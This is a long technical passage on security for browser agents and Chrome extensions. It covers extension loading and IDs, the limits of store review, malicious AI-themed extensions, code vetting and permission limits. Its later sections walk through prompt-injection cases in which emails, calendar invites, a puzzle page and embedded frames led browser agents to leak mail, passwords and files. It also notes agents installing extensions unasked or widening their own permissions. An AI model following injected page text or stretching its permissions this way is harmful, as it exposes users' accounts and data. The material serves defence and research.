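ArchiveBox already used a separate directory. In January 2026, Nick Sweeting asked for an exception that would let ArchiveBox load extensions over a port, and offered to keep the "unsafe" flag and accept a visible warning. Dunk replied that Google had already considered some of these safeguards. The change had also been in place for more than six months, so he didn't expect Google to reconsider it.

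Dunk's suggested workaround, a program that forwards commands to the pipe, would solve the technical problem. But unless the program checks who is connecting, any software on the computer could tell it to load an extension, which the pipe was meant to prevent. A builder who uses this workaround should require a secret from each process that connects and forward only the commands that the job needs.

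### What the change means for agents

The removal helps ordinary users, who never used the switch, because malware can no longer use it. It's hard to know how much safer they are, because neither Dunk nor Chen published figures on the abuse. Malware that already runs on a computer has other options, including the fake policies, but each takes more work than adding a few words to the command that starts Chrome.

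Agent builders now have three main ways to use an unreviewed extension. Chrome for Testing is the easiest to automate and keeps the extension out of the user's everyday browser. Some websites may treat it differently from ordinary Chrome, which matters to a project like ArchiveBox but not to most agents. A builder who needs ordinary Chrome can use the pipe with a separate directory, which works well when a single program controls the browser.

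The third way is to ask the user to click "Load unpacked" in the profile they already have. This requires the least programming and lets the agent use the user's existing logins, but it is the riskiest option. The extension stays in the profile after the task ends, with access to real accounts, and developer mode has to stay on. Google's restriction was meant to keep unreviewed code away from ordinary users, but it can lead builders to put that code in the profile where it could do the most damage. If an agent needs everyday logins, its maker should publish the extension in the store.

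### Extension IDs

Chrome identifies each extension by a string of 32 letters. For an unpacked extension, it normally derives this ID from the folder's path. The code of Chromium (2014) computes a SHA-256 hash of the path, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if the path changes at all. It keeps the first 16 bytes, writes each as two hexadecimal digits, and replaces the digits 0 to f with the letters a to p.

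If the hash begins with the bytes 3f and a0, the digit 3 becomes d, f becomes p, a becomes k and 0 becomes a, so the ID begins "dpka". The ID serves as the host name in an extension's internal address, and some software would treat an all-number host name as an IP address. The substitution prevents this by replacing every digit with a letter.

The ID depends on the folder's path, so it stays the same even if someone replaces all the code inside, but changes if they rename the folder. Two computers produce the same ID if the path is identical, even in different Chromium-based browsers, as a developer explained in *unpacked Extension ID same on different devices* (2022). On Windows, Chromium capitalizes the drive letter before computing the ID, so "c:" and "C:" give the same ID.

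A packaged extension gets its ID from its developer's public key instead. If the developer copies that key into the `key` field of a local copy's manifest, Chrome gives the local copy the same ID as the store version. Google recommends this during development because other software often recognises an extension by its ID. For example, a server may accept requests from only one extension, and websites and other extensions use the ID to send it messages. In native messaging, the companion program's configuration file lists the IDs of the extensions that may connect.

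If the ID changes, these connections break. For example, if a user moves an agent's unpacked extension out of the downloads folder, the companion program may reject its connection. Adding the new ID to the companion's list fixes the problem, but the companion then accepts connections from any code at that path. If another program can write to the folder, it can take over the connection without changing the ID.

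A matching ID doesn't prove that the code came from the store. The key in the manifest is public, and extensions downloaded from the store include it, according to a contributor to the Mozilla forum thread *Allow upload .zip file without extension ID via AMO web UI*. A modified local copy can therefore have the same ID as the store version. A packaged extension's signature shows that someone with the matching private key approved the contents, but Chrome doesn't require a signature for an unpacked extension. An attacker would still have to get the copy into the browser, either by persuading the user to load it or by running code on the computer.

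Software that relies on an ID should therefore also check how the extension was installed. Chromium records this for each extension, and Island's *extensions in chromium and where to find them* lists separate labels for "Load unpacked", the command line and policy. OpenClaw's *Chrome extension* describes an installer that accepts an unpacked copy only if Chrome lists it as unpacked, the recorded path leads exactly to OpenClaw's own folder, and the ID matches that path. The installer ignores the extension's name, which anyone can copy. But it identifies the store version by its exact store ID, so a local copy with the store key might pass. The path check also can't detect altered files inside OpenClaw's folder.

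### Firefox

Firefox is stricter about permanent installation, which its ordinary version allows only for extensions that Mozilla, its maker, has signed. A developer can load unsigned code as a temporary add-on, which disappears when Firefox closes. The same rule applies when a program loads the extension. Mozilla's *Bug 1958723* describes how `webExtension.install` rejected an extension that could be loaded by hand. Firefox 138 was trying to install it permanently, which fails for unsigned and unpacked extensions, so Mozilla changed the command to install temporarily. Mozilla's *Extensions* documents an option for permanent installation, which is off by default. A temporary add-on is inconvenient for an agent that has to survive restarts, because it must be loaded again each time. But an experimental extension can't stay unnoticed in a Firefox profile for months, as it can in Chrome with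 developer mode on.

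## Checking the extension's code, with and without store review

Users who install an agent's extension from the Chrome Web Store rely partly on Google's review of the code, while those who load the same extension from a folder have to check the code themselves or trust its author. Researchers keep finding malicious extensions that passed store review, many of them posing as AI tools, so some of the checks below are worth making on store extensions too.

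### What store review examines

Google checks each submission against the store's policies using automated and manual methods, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Most reviews finish within a few days. New developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and large code changes can prompt a closer review. Reviewers have to verify that an extension needs each permission it requests and uses it appropriately. Google lets developers compact their code by removing spaces and shortening names, but bans obfuscation (making code deliberately hard to read).

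The Chrome Web Store may list an extension without a person having read its code. Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* describes an automatic review of each new item and regular manual reviews of higher-risk items. An agent's extension usually requests broad access, which attracts scrutiny. Google doesn't verify that a listing's ratings and user reviews are authentic, so a high rating is weak evidence that an extension is safe.

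Review would achieve little if an extension could download new code afterward. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* therefore requires that reviewers be able to work out everything an extension does from the submitted code. The extension may not load a script from a server, fetch text and execute it as code, or include an interpreter that runs complex commands received as data. It may download a configuration file that turns features on or off if all the logic is already in the package.

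As an exception, the policy allows an extension to run logic from a remote source through the debugger or user scripts functions if it uses them for their documented purpose. Many relay extensions depend on this exception because they carry out commands from outside. Even a reviewer who reads every line of a relay's code can't know what commands it will receive later.

Chrome only partly enforces the ban on remote code. Its default settings block some ways of running it, but Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* says a browser can't guard against an extension that contains its own interpreter for downloaded commands. The ban is a store policy, so it doesn't apply to unpacked extensions.

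The store's rules on data became stricter in 2026. In *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, Walton (2026) announced that extensions may collect only the data strictly necessary for their disclosed purpose, with enforcement from August 1. Developers must also tell users if their data practices change after installation. Google now has clearer grounds for removing an extension that harvests browsing data, but its reviewers still have to detect the harvesting.

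### Updates and takedowns

Updates go through the same review system. If an update requests permissions the user hasn't granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user approves them. An update that misuses existing permissions doesn't need the user's approval. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a working extension that requested broad permissions it didn't need and contained dormant infrastructure. DomainTools suspects that the extension's developers were preparing a malicious update that users wouldn't have to approve.

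Google also re-reviews published extensions periodically and in response to user reports. For a minor violation, it typically gives the developer 7 to 30 days to fix it. The extension stays in the store during that time, and Google doesn't notify users. For a more serious violation, Google removes the listing immediately, but installed copies keep running. Chrome disables them only if the developer leaves the problem unresolved for several weeks, and users can turn them back on. If Google finds malware, it disables the extension on every device and users can't re-enable it.

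Disabling an extension doesn't undo what it has done. Scripts it injected can keep running until the user leaves the page, and cookies it altered may remain. If an agent's profile contained a malicious extension, the agent's owner should close the open pages, sign out everywhere of the accounts used in that profile, and change any exposed passwords.

### What review has missed

For *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher of the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 extensions with AI-related keywords in the name or description. All were released in the Chrome Web Store between January 1 and September 15, 2025. They filtered the extensions for warning signs, such as a publisher with a bad record, obfuscated code or connections to suspicious domains, and then reviewed the candidates by hand. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions,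 about 2.8% of the sample.

Seetharam and colleagues then added 187 malicious extensions that other researchers had already disclosed, for a total of 341. The relevant figure for store review is therefore the 154 new detections out of 5,551. They count 29 of the 341 as themed around generative AI. One sentence in the paper places all 29 among the new detections, but this must be a mistake, because the paper's own list of them has 30 entries and credits 18 to earlier disclosures.

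That is probably a minimum for the sample, because the filter is unlikely to have caught everything. It isn't an estimate for the whole store, since new extensions with fashionable keywords may attract more impostors than most. There are also fewer attackers than extensions, as two campaigns the team uncovered included at least 68 and 75 extensions. In the first, a supposed photo editor sent users to a fake error message that urged them to download another browser, which earned the publisher a commission.

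It can be hard to decide what counts as malicious. One of the 154, Supersonic AI, was an email assistant with 26 users. It sent whole email threads to its developer's server to generate replies, and any assistant that uses a remote model has to do something similar. More worryingly, it also sent messages the user had only opened, so that it could summarise them, and one of these contained a LinkedIn verification code. A genuine browser agent may also send page contents to a server, so a checker has to find out whose server it is and whether the user agreed to send that much.

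OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two malicious AI assistant extensions with more than 900,000 users between them. One had Google's "Featured" badge. Both copied a genuine sidebar made by AITOPIA, and their chat feature worked, but every 30 minutes they sent the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to the attackers.

On December 29, 2025, OX Security reported to Google that two Chrome extensions were stealing users' AI chats. Both were still available the next day, but were no longer in the store when SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. Microsoft detected related activity in more than 20,000 organisations' accounts. It also found that updates turned data collection back on for users who had declined it.

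Some attackers can change what an extension does without updating it. In 2026, Natalie Zargarov of LayerX, a browser security company now part of Akamai, described 32 extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores with more than 6,150 users. They posed as text counters, note-taking apps and other small tools. Most downloaded a configuration file from the same address and checked every page the user visited against a list of websites in the file. If a site matched, the extension redirected the tab to an address in the file.

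The operators could therefore change the extensions' behaviour without submitting anything for review. Zargarov once found the file empty, but several days later it contained rules for sending shoppers through links that earned the operators a commission. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as material the browser executes, which excludes data such as JSON, a common format for configuration files. A reviewer looking only for downloaded scripts could have missed the scheme.

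An extension can do harm without any scripts of its own. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users* reported on a group of search hijackers that researchers at the security company Socket had identified. Many used a manifest setting that replaces the default search engine, sending searches through the operators' servers on the way to Bing or Yahoo. One, Safe Game Search, consisted of a manifest and three icons, according to Melablog's *Queste estensioni di Chrome sono pericolose*.

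Microsoft (2026) described a fake Perplexity extension that used a setting to send searches to a lookalike domain. The real extension uses the same setting to add its search service to the address bar, so a checker has to look at the web address in the setting to tell them apart.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reported the case closest to a real agent's extension. An extension called "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control" requested the debugger permission and access to all sites. According to its store listing, all processing was local. But when the user clicked "Connect", the extension opened a persistent connection to a remote server and accepted more than 30 commands, including ones that took screenshots, read the browsing history and ran code in the active tab.

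Unit 42 classified the extension as a remote access trojan, malware that gives an attacker control from afar. It described what the server could do but did not report observing any theft. A legitimate relay might have almost the same manifest. This extension differed mainly in that its listing made a false promise and a remote server gave it commands. Unit 42 reported 18 high-risk extensions to Google, which removed some and warned the owners of others.

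### A trusted extension that changed hands

QuickLens, a Chrome extension that let people search parts of their screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and a Featured badge. Its ownership reportedly changed in early February 2026, and users received a malicious update on February 17, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*.

Version 5.8 removed security headers from web pages, including the one that limits which scripts a page can run. According to SC Media, it then ran scripts that tried to steal cryptocurrency and showed ClickFix prompts, which are fake messages that trick people into running malware themselves. The security company Annex Security said the case summed up the supply chain problem with extensions (The Hacker News, 2026).

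The QuickLens update requested two new permissions, `webRequest` and `declarativeNetRequestWithHostAccess`, neither of which triggers a warning of its own. Google recommends the second for extensions that already have access to the sites they need. If QuickLens already had access to all sites, Chrome probably had no reason to pause the update and ask for approval.

In August 2026, Socket found a larger operation of this kind, with 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge (Zanki, 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*). CyberInsider reported that the attackers had created 14 of the 19 and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. One of the acquired extensions had around 70,000 Chrome users when the malicious code arrived. Google removed the Chrome version, but the Edge version was still serving malware when Socket published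 its findings.

### Weighing a store extension against an unpacked one

A store extension has passed some review, and Chrome validates its contents. But whoever controls the publisher's account can replace the code on every user's computer, sometimes overnight. If an unpacked extension's project changes hands, the new owner can't do this, because the user's copy changes only when someone edits its folder.

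That only helps if the copy was safe to begin with, and even a safe copy misses security fixes until the user installs them. Its behaviour can also change if it downloads configuration or takes commands from a server. Chrome lets unpacked extensions read files on the computer by default, whereas a store extension can do so only if the user turns on "Allow access to file URLs". Turning this setting off before using an unpacked extension is sensible, unless the agent needs local files.

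For most people, the store version from a known publisher is the better choice. The QuickLens users were unlucky, but few of them could have judged the code of an unpacked copy. An unpacked extension is better when someone competent has checked that exact version, protects its folder and follows the project's security notices.

### A procedure for checking unreviewed code

1. Establish who publishes the extension. Start from the agent maker's own website and follow its link to the code, because a name and logo are easy to copy. Find out whether the project has changed hands recently. In several cases that LayerX examined, the listed owner changed shortly before a malicious update, and earlier versions had been clean.

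2. Fix one version. On GitHub, record the full commit hash, a fingerprint that identifies the exact contents of the project at one moment. A link to the latest version may lead to different code tomorrow, and a maintainer can move a version label. Use the recorded commit for all the remaining steps.

3. Build the extension from source. A ready-made ZIP file can contain code that isn't in the public project. Use the versions of outside libraries that the project's lock file records, and build in a virtual machine or container that holds no passwords, since build scripts can run code of their own. If the publisher also offers a ZIP, compare it with the result and ask about any differences that the build tools don't explain. If the publisher provides only obfuscated code, don't use it.

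4. Compare the requested permissions with the stated function. Unit 42 gives the example of a translation extension, which needs to read and change text on pages and contact a translation service. This one could also monitor web traffic on every site and change the browser's proxy settings, which determine the servers that traffic passes through. Read the rest of the manifest too, especially any setting that replaces the search engine.

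5. Search the code for remote code and outgoing connections. `eval` and `new Function` turn text into code, while `fetch`, `XMLHttpRequest` and `WebSocket` contact servers. List every address and trace what the extension does with each download. A file of button labels is harmless, but a file of websites and redirect addresses lets its owner steer the browser. Decode any encoded text, because the campaign that Zargarov found hid its targets this way. A coding agent can help with the reading, but comments in the code could contain a prompt injection, so a person should check the important findings.

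6. Run the extension in an empty profile and watch its traffic. Use invented data and no real accounts. Inspect the service worker's connections as well as the page's, because the page's network log leaves out requests the worker makes. Try every feature, then leave the extension running for several hours. A short test could have missed the fake AI assistants' half-hourly uploads, and a test on the wrong day would have found Zargarov's configuration file empty. Clean traffic therefore can't make up for code that nobody has read.

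7. Repeat the checks on every update, starting with a comparison of the old and new manifests. Seetharam and colleagues examined a fake DeepSeek assistant whose first two versions were clean. Version 3.0.1 added the address of a malicious server, but its authors had also obfuscated the 8,000-line background script afresh. A comparison then showed so many differences that the new address was easy to miss. Comparing readable source code avoids most of this noise.

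The later steps take far more time than the first four. If the publisher is unknown or the permissions make no sense, the checker can reject the extension without reading thousands of lines of code.

### The procedure applied to a small manifest

Suppose a company offers an extension that lets an agent on the user's computer fill in claims on one expenses website. The extension isn't in the store. The company's own site links to the code, and the user has fixed a version and built it. The manifest is invented, but it has problems of the kinds described above:

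```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Expense Relay",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "permissions": [
    "storage", "nativeMessaging",
    "cookies", "webRequest", "proxy"
  ],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "content_scripts": [{
    "matches": ["<all_urls>"],
    "js": ["reader.js"]
  }],
  "externally_connectable": {
    "matches": ["https://*.expense-relay.example/*"]
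  }
}
```

Two of the permissions fit the stated function. The extension uses `nativeMessaging` to communicate with the agent, and `storage` only lets it save its own data.

The other three permissions don't fit the extension's purpose. The browser attaches the login cookie automatically when the agent submits a claim, so the extension doesn't need to read cookies. Combined with `<all_urls>`, which matches every website, the `cookies` permission would expose the user's bank and email sessions. `webRequest` would let the extension monitor traffic on the same sites, and `proxy` would let it send that traffic through a server the publisher chooses.

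The pattern `<all_urls>` appears in both `host_permissions` and `content_scripts`, so if the user narrows only the first, `reader.js` will still run on every page. The last entry, `externally_connectable`, allows pages on the publisher's website to send messages to the extension. The extension should take commands only from the local agent, so the product doesn't need this second route.

Next, the user searches the code and finds that `background.js` downloads `rules.json` from the publisher at startup. If the file lists only form field names, the user can save a copy in the extension's folder and change the code to read that copy. If each entry contains a website and an address to open, the publisher can redirect the browser at any time, so the user should reject the extension.

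Let's say the file lists only field names. The user can then cut the manifest down:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Expense Relay",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "nativeMessaging"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "content_scripts": [{
    "matches": ["https://expenses.example/*"],
    "js": ["reader.js"]
  }]
}
```

The user loads this version in an empty profile and files a claim with a test account. If that works, the extension didn't need the deleted permissions for that task. If something breaks, the error should show which function the extension tried to use, and the user can ask the developer why.

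Chrome enforces the shorter manifest, so the deletions protect the user even if the search missed some harmful code. But an extension doesn't need permission for a site to send data to a server that accepts its requests. `background.js` could still send the contents of expense claims to the publisher, so the user has to watch the traffic during the test. After an update, the user has to compare the publisher's old and new manifests and make the same cuts again.

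### Agents that write or load extensions

When a coding agent develops an extension, every edit is effectively an update that nobody has reviewed. Google's *Debug Chrome extensions with AI agents* describes how an agent can use Chrome DevTools for agents, the toolset behind the Chrome DevTools MCP server, to install an unpacked extension from a folder, reload it after a change, trigger its default action as if a user had clicked its icon, and uninstall it. The `--categoryExtensions` flag turns these tools on.

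The server accepts extensions only from permitted folders, such as the project directory. If the agent tries to install one from elsewhere, it gets an "Access denied" error. The user can allow another folder with `--filesystemRoot`.

This restriction makes it harder for an agent to install an extension from the downloads folder, although an agent that can run shell commands might first copy the files into the project directory. It doesn't protect against the agent's own edits, because the agent writes its code in that directory.

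In one of Google's example prompts, a user asks an agent to add the `activeTab` permission to an extension's manifest, reload the extension and trigger its default action. The agent edits the file, calls the reload tool and checks for errors. `activeTab` is a narrow permission, but an agent could add the debugger permission or access to all sites in the same way. Because the extension is unpacked, nobody has to approve the change unless the agent's software requires approval.

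An agent can do this without bad intentions. It may request access to every site because that makes an error disappear. A page where the agent tests the extension could also contain a prompt injection with instructions to add a permission.

Agents can also install other people's extensions. Microsoft observed agentic browsers downloading the two fake AI assistants without the user's explicit approval, though it didn't name the browsers or give a number. Chromium's FAQ rules out using the debugger permission to install extensions, so an agent that works through a relay shouldn't be able to install them that way. Google's extension tools are designed to let an agent install extensions.

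Checking the folder before the extension loads isn't enough if the agent can still write to it. Suppose a person approves the code in the morning and the agent reloads the extension in the afternoon. Chrome will load whatever is in the folder at that point, under the same extension ID. An automatic check just before each reload leaves less time for the code to change, but Chrome will still load any change made between the check and the reload.

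After approving a version, the person copies it to a folder that the agent's account on the computer can read but not change, so that the agent can't alter the approved code. Marking the files read-only isn't enough if the agent's account owns them, because the agent could remove the mark. The agent must also be unable to rename or replace the parent folder. Otherwise, it could put different code at the same path. If the agent runs in a container, the container can mount the approved folder as read-only.

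Hashes help detect changes that get past these protections. The person computes a SHA-256 hash of every approved file and stores the list where the agent can't edit it. The program that starts the browser recomputes the hashes and stops the launch if any file has been changed, removed or added. It should check the read-only copy, since the agent could alter a writable folder between the check and the launch. Matching hashes show only that the files are the ones the person approved, so they can't make up for a careless review.

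While an agent is developing an extension, it needs a writable folder and can work freely in Chrome for Testing with a temporary profile and test accounts. Before the extension goes into a browser with real logins, a person should review the changes and copy the approved version to the protected folder. A short script outside the agent's control can compare the manifest with a list of allowed permissions and websites, and stop the release if the manifest includes anything not on the list.

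## Limiting what the extension and the agent may do

An extension that relays an agent's commands can do damage even if its code passes every check, because it also carries out the commands of an agent that has been misled. There are therefore two things to restrict, the extension and the agent. Chrome's permissions and an organisation's policies restrict what the extension's code can do, regardless of who sends the commands. Site lists and confirmations restrict the agent, and they mostly depend on software that the agent's maker wrote.

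### Site access and optional permissions

The manifest of an extension that files expense claims can list a single website, and Chrome then blocks the extension's scripts on every other site. If the manifest lists all sites, the user can still restrict access in Chrome's settings, either to chosen sites or to pages where they click the extension's icon.

The `activeTab` permission gives an extension access to the current page when the user clicks the extension. Chromium compares this to sharing a page with an app on an Android phone. The permission suits an assistant that summarises the page in front of the user, but not an agent that has to open six airline sites by itself. It fails if nobody is there to click.

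A developer can also mark permissions as optional. Chrome doesn't grant these at installation. The extension requests them when it needs them, and the user accepts or refuses in a dialog. For example, an agent's extension could wait to request access to downloads until the user first wants to save a file. But the dialog tends to appear in the middle of a task, when the user has a strong reason to accept. If an update adds an optional permission, Chrome doesn't pause the extension, because it hasn't granted that permission yet. Anyone comparing manifests after an update should therefore read the optional list too.

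Administrators of managed browsers can restrict what extensions can do on particular sites. The `runtime_blocked_hosts` policy setting stops an extension from injecting scripts into the listed sites, watching or altering their network requests, and reading or changing their cookies, according to Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description*. The `runtime_allowed_hosts` setting makes exceptions, so a company could block everything under `example.com` except `expenses.example.com`. Each list holds up to 100 entries and Chrome discards the rest, so a company can't list every sensitive site its staff might use. Microsoft Edge has the same settings.

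The administrator can apply these settings to one extension by its ID or use a default entry, which Google says covers only extensions without their own entry. An administrator who writes a separate entry for the agent's extension should therefore repeat the blocked sites there.

### What the debugger permission overrides

A short site list does little to limit an extension whose manifest also requests the `debugger` permission. Suppose Expense Relay, the invented extension from the previous section, listed only `https://expenses.example/*` but also requested `debugger`. Its content script would run only on the expenses site, but its service worker could attach to a tab showing the user's bank, read the page and click in it.

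Users can't revoke the extension's debugger permission and keep the extension. According to a comment in Chromium's code, they can withhold access to sites but not function permissions, so setting the extension to run only "on click" leaves the debugger permission in place.

The permission also lets an extension attach to frames, which are separate documents embedded in a page, often from other sites. If a relay has its own list of allowed sites but checks only the tab's address, it may let the agent read a frame from a site that isn't on the list.

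Chromium's position is that the debugger permission lets an extension automate any website but not the browser itself. An extension with the permission shouldn't be able to operate Chrome's settings, install other extensions, or download and run a program. Extensions may open and close Chrome's internal pages, whose addresses begin with `chrome://`, but may not read or change them. Packet Storm's *CVE 2014 3172* records that extensions with the debugger permission could reach those pages until version 37, in 2014, because Chrome didn't check a tab's address before letting an extension attach to it.

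According to Google, an extension also cannot access another extension's background page unless Chrome was started with the switch `--silent-debugger-extension-api`. It is worth checking that the program that launches the agent's browser doesn't add this switch. An extension cannot access private windows unless the user turns on a setting for that extension.

An organisation's list of blocked sites is supposed to apply even to extensions with the debugger permission, but the researcher ndevtk (2025) found a bug that let such an extension read cookies from blocked sites. Another bug, since fixed, exposed local files to an extension even when the user had turned off its file access. In both cases, Chrome applied the limit to the extension's ordinary functions but not to debugger commands that did the same thing. The blocklist is still the best available way to limit which sites a relay extension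 can access, but an administrator should test it with a dummy account on a harmless site before relying on it.

| Limit | Who sets it | Effect on an extension with the debugger permission |
|---|---|---|
| Named sites in the manifest | The developer, or a user who edits an unpacked copy | Restricts its content scripts, but not its debugger commands |
| Site access on click or on chosen sites | The user | Leaves the debugger permission in place |
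| `runtime_blocked_hosts` | An administrator | Should keep it off the listed sites, though bugs have let it through |
| `blocked_permissions` | An administrator | Stops it from installing or loading if `debugger` is on the list |

The last setting is useful even when the agent needs the debugger permission. An administrator can forbid that permission in the default entry and allow it in a separate entry for the agent's extension, so that no other extension can use it to control tabs.

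### Site lists and confirmations for the agent

Chrome can't restrict most relay extensions to a few sites, so the agent's own software has to. OpenClaw, for example, has modes that set which tabs its agent may use. Claude's Chrome extension asks the user to approve sites and actions, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three ways to configure it.

In the manual mode, Claude writes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on those sites without asking again, except before sensitive steps such as downloading a file or entering personal information. It must also ask before going to a site outside the plan. In the automatic mode, a classifier (a model trained to tell safe actions from unsafe ones) reviews each action and blocks or pauses anything suspicious. The third mode skips approvals and has no automatic checks.

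In the August 2025 pilot, the default was to ask the user before risky actions. The Cowork side panel now defaults to the automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Users get fewer interruptions, but a model now makes many of the decisions they used to make.

Users can also grant permanent permission for a site, though Claude still asks before downloading files, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations there. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can set a list of allowed or blocked sites, and users can't override a block. Anthropic recommends a restrictive list for organisations with sensitive data. It also recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

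Anthropic also bans certain actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting anything, and following instructions found in emails or web pages. It doesn't explain what enforces these bans. When the user skips approvals, no automatic check runs, so the bans presumably depend on the model's training, which attackers use prompt injection to overcome.

A list of allowed sites would have stopped the attack on OpenAI's Operator in which a GitHub issue sent the agent to Hacker News for the user's email address. The task concerned GitHub, so Hacker News wouldn't have been on the list. But a list gives much less protection when the agent works in a mailbox. Anyone can send the user an email, the private data is in the same place, and the agent can email that data out without leaving the site.

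Confirmations cover that gap only if the user reads them and understands what is at stake. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) thought it unreasonable to expect this of ordinary users. A vague request to continue is easy to approve out of habit. After its own tests, LayerX proposed that agents ask before reading from a signed-in account and name the account, as in "I'm about to copy data from your GitHub repository. Continue?" This helps the user notice which account is involved, but it assumes that a person clicked the button, which isn't certain if another extension can forge the approval.

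### Google's site sets for the agent in Chrome

Google controls both the agent and the browser, so it can enforce a site list in the browser rather than in the model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives each task its own list of origins. An origin is roughly one website, and browsers normally stop one origin from reading another's data. The agent can only read origins marked "read-only", but it can read, click and type on those marked "read-writable".

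Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket on a supermarket's site. The agent needs only read access to the recipe site but write access to the supermarket's. If a comment under the recipe contains a prompt injection, the agent might still buy the wrong flour, but it shouldn't be able to open the user's email.

A component called a gating function decides which sites the task needs. It receives no web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. If the agent proposes a new site, or a page redirects the browser to one, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome can also withhold embedded frames from unrelated sites, so the agent doesn't receive a banner ad that would be visible to a person on the same page. Chrome restricts addresses that the model generates to known public ones, because an agent could leak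 private data by writing it into the address of a page it opens.

Google adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews every action before Chrome performs it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so it has less information than the agent, but it only has to approve or reject. Chrome also has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Because the list is fixed, this check doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

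Parker writes that the first version, which was simpler than the design, tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not yet everything it could read. Limits on reading matter because an agent that has seen private data can repeat it on any site where it is allowed to type.

### Anthropic's attack rates since 2025

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures on how often page content misdirects an agent working through a Chrome extension. In August 2025, it tested its pilot version with 123 cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when Claude acted without asking and had no added safeguards. With safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%, which Willison still called a catastrophic failure rate.

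By the time Anthropic released the extension to all paying customers in August 2026, it had retired the evaluation it developed around the pilot, because none of the attacks in it still worked against its newer models. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them, supplied stronger attacks for a replacement. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the figures for the new test.

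| Published | Model and safeguards | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version, no added safeguards | 123 cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Pilot version, with safeguards | 123 cases | 11.2% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | Stronger attacks | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | Stronger attacks | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Stronger attacks | 3.8% |
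| August 2026 | Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, current safeguards | Stronger attacks | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, current safeguards | Stronger attacks | 0.3% |

Currently, probes scan web content for likely injections before Claude acts on it, and the classifier reviews actions. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

The rows for 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differ and the newer unprotected rates count only attacks the model encountered. Within the 2026 test, most of the improvement came from the model. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 cut the rate by more than three quarters without any safeguards, while the older safeguards barely lowered the rate for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's safety page for the extension lists a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from a different internal test.

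A rate of zero means that no attack in the test worked, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, which was not limited to browsers. Anthropic warns users that the risk isn't zero.

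### What outside researchers reported in 2026

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity took over five browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge) with ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. With Claude, the user only had to ask for a summary of an inbox that contained one email the attacker had prepared. The attack copied out the user's Gmail messages, shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, and took over their Slack and X accounts. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that it worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

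In the attack on Comet, a calendar invitation led the agent to the user's unlocked 1Password extension, and the attacker obtained the entire password vault. The agent had no special permission to access the passwords, but an agent that can click can use anything unlocked in the browser.

Some vendors issued patches, while others said the behaviour was intended. Zenity bypassed one of Perplexity's fixes twice. The demonstrations came about three weeks before Anthropic published its new figures, and Zenity had informed the vendors beforehand, so Anthropic may have blocked some of these attacks by then.

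LayerX misled six agents with a web page posing as a puzzle game. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, and an agent that accepted this premise then acted as if its usual safety rules were suspended too. In the last level, the agent had to fetch login details from the user's code repository, and none of the six flagged the theft. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, but LayerX said Anthropic's patch didn't hold, and Perplexity closed the report without acting, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so its results concern older versions.

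The same-origin policy is the browser rule that keeps a page on one site from reading a page on another. An agent that reads everything on the screen can still carry data from one site to another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) looked at what happens after an injection succeeds, examining seven agents in January and February 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out an attack on Atlas using a malicious page that contained a form and a frame from another site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent read the frame and typed its contents into the form, which sent them to the attacker. The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other pages embed it and its login cookies still apply inside the frame.

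Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found the preconditions for this attack in Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini. The missing read-only set may explain the Gemini result, which came less than two months after Parker's announcement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can inject scripts into pages. Brave, Edge and Firefox had safer designs at the time, mainly because their agents could do less.

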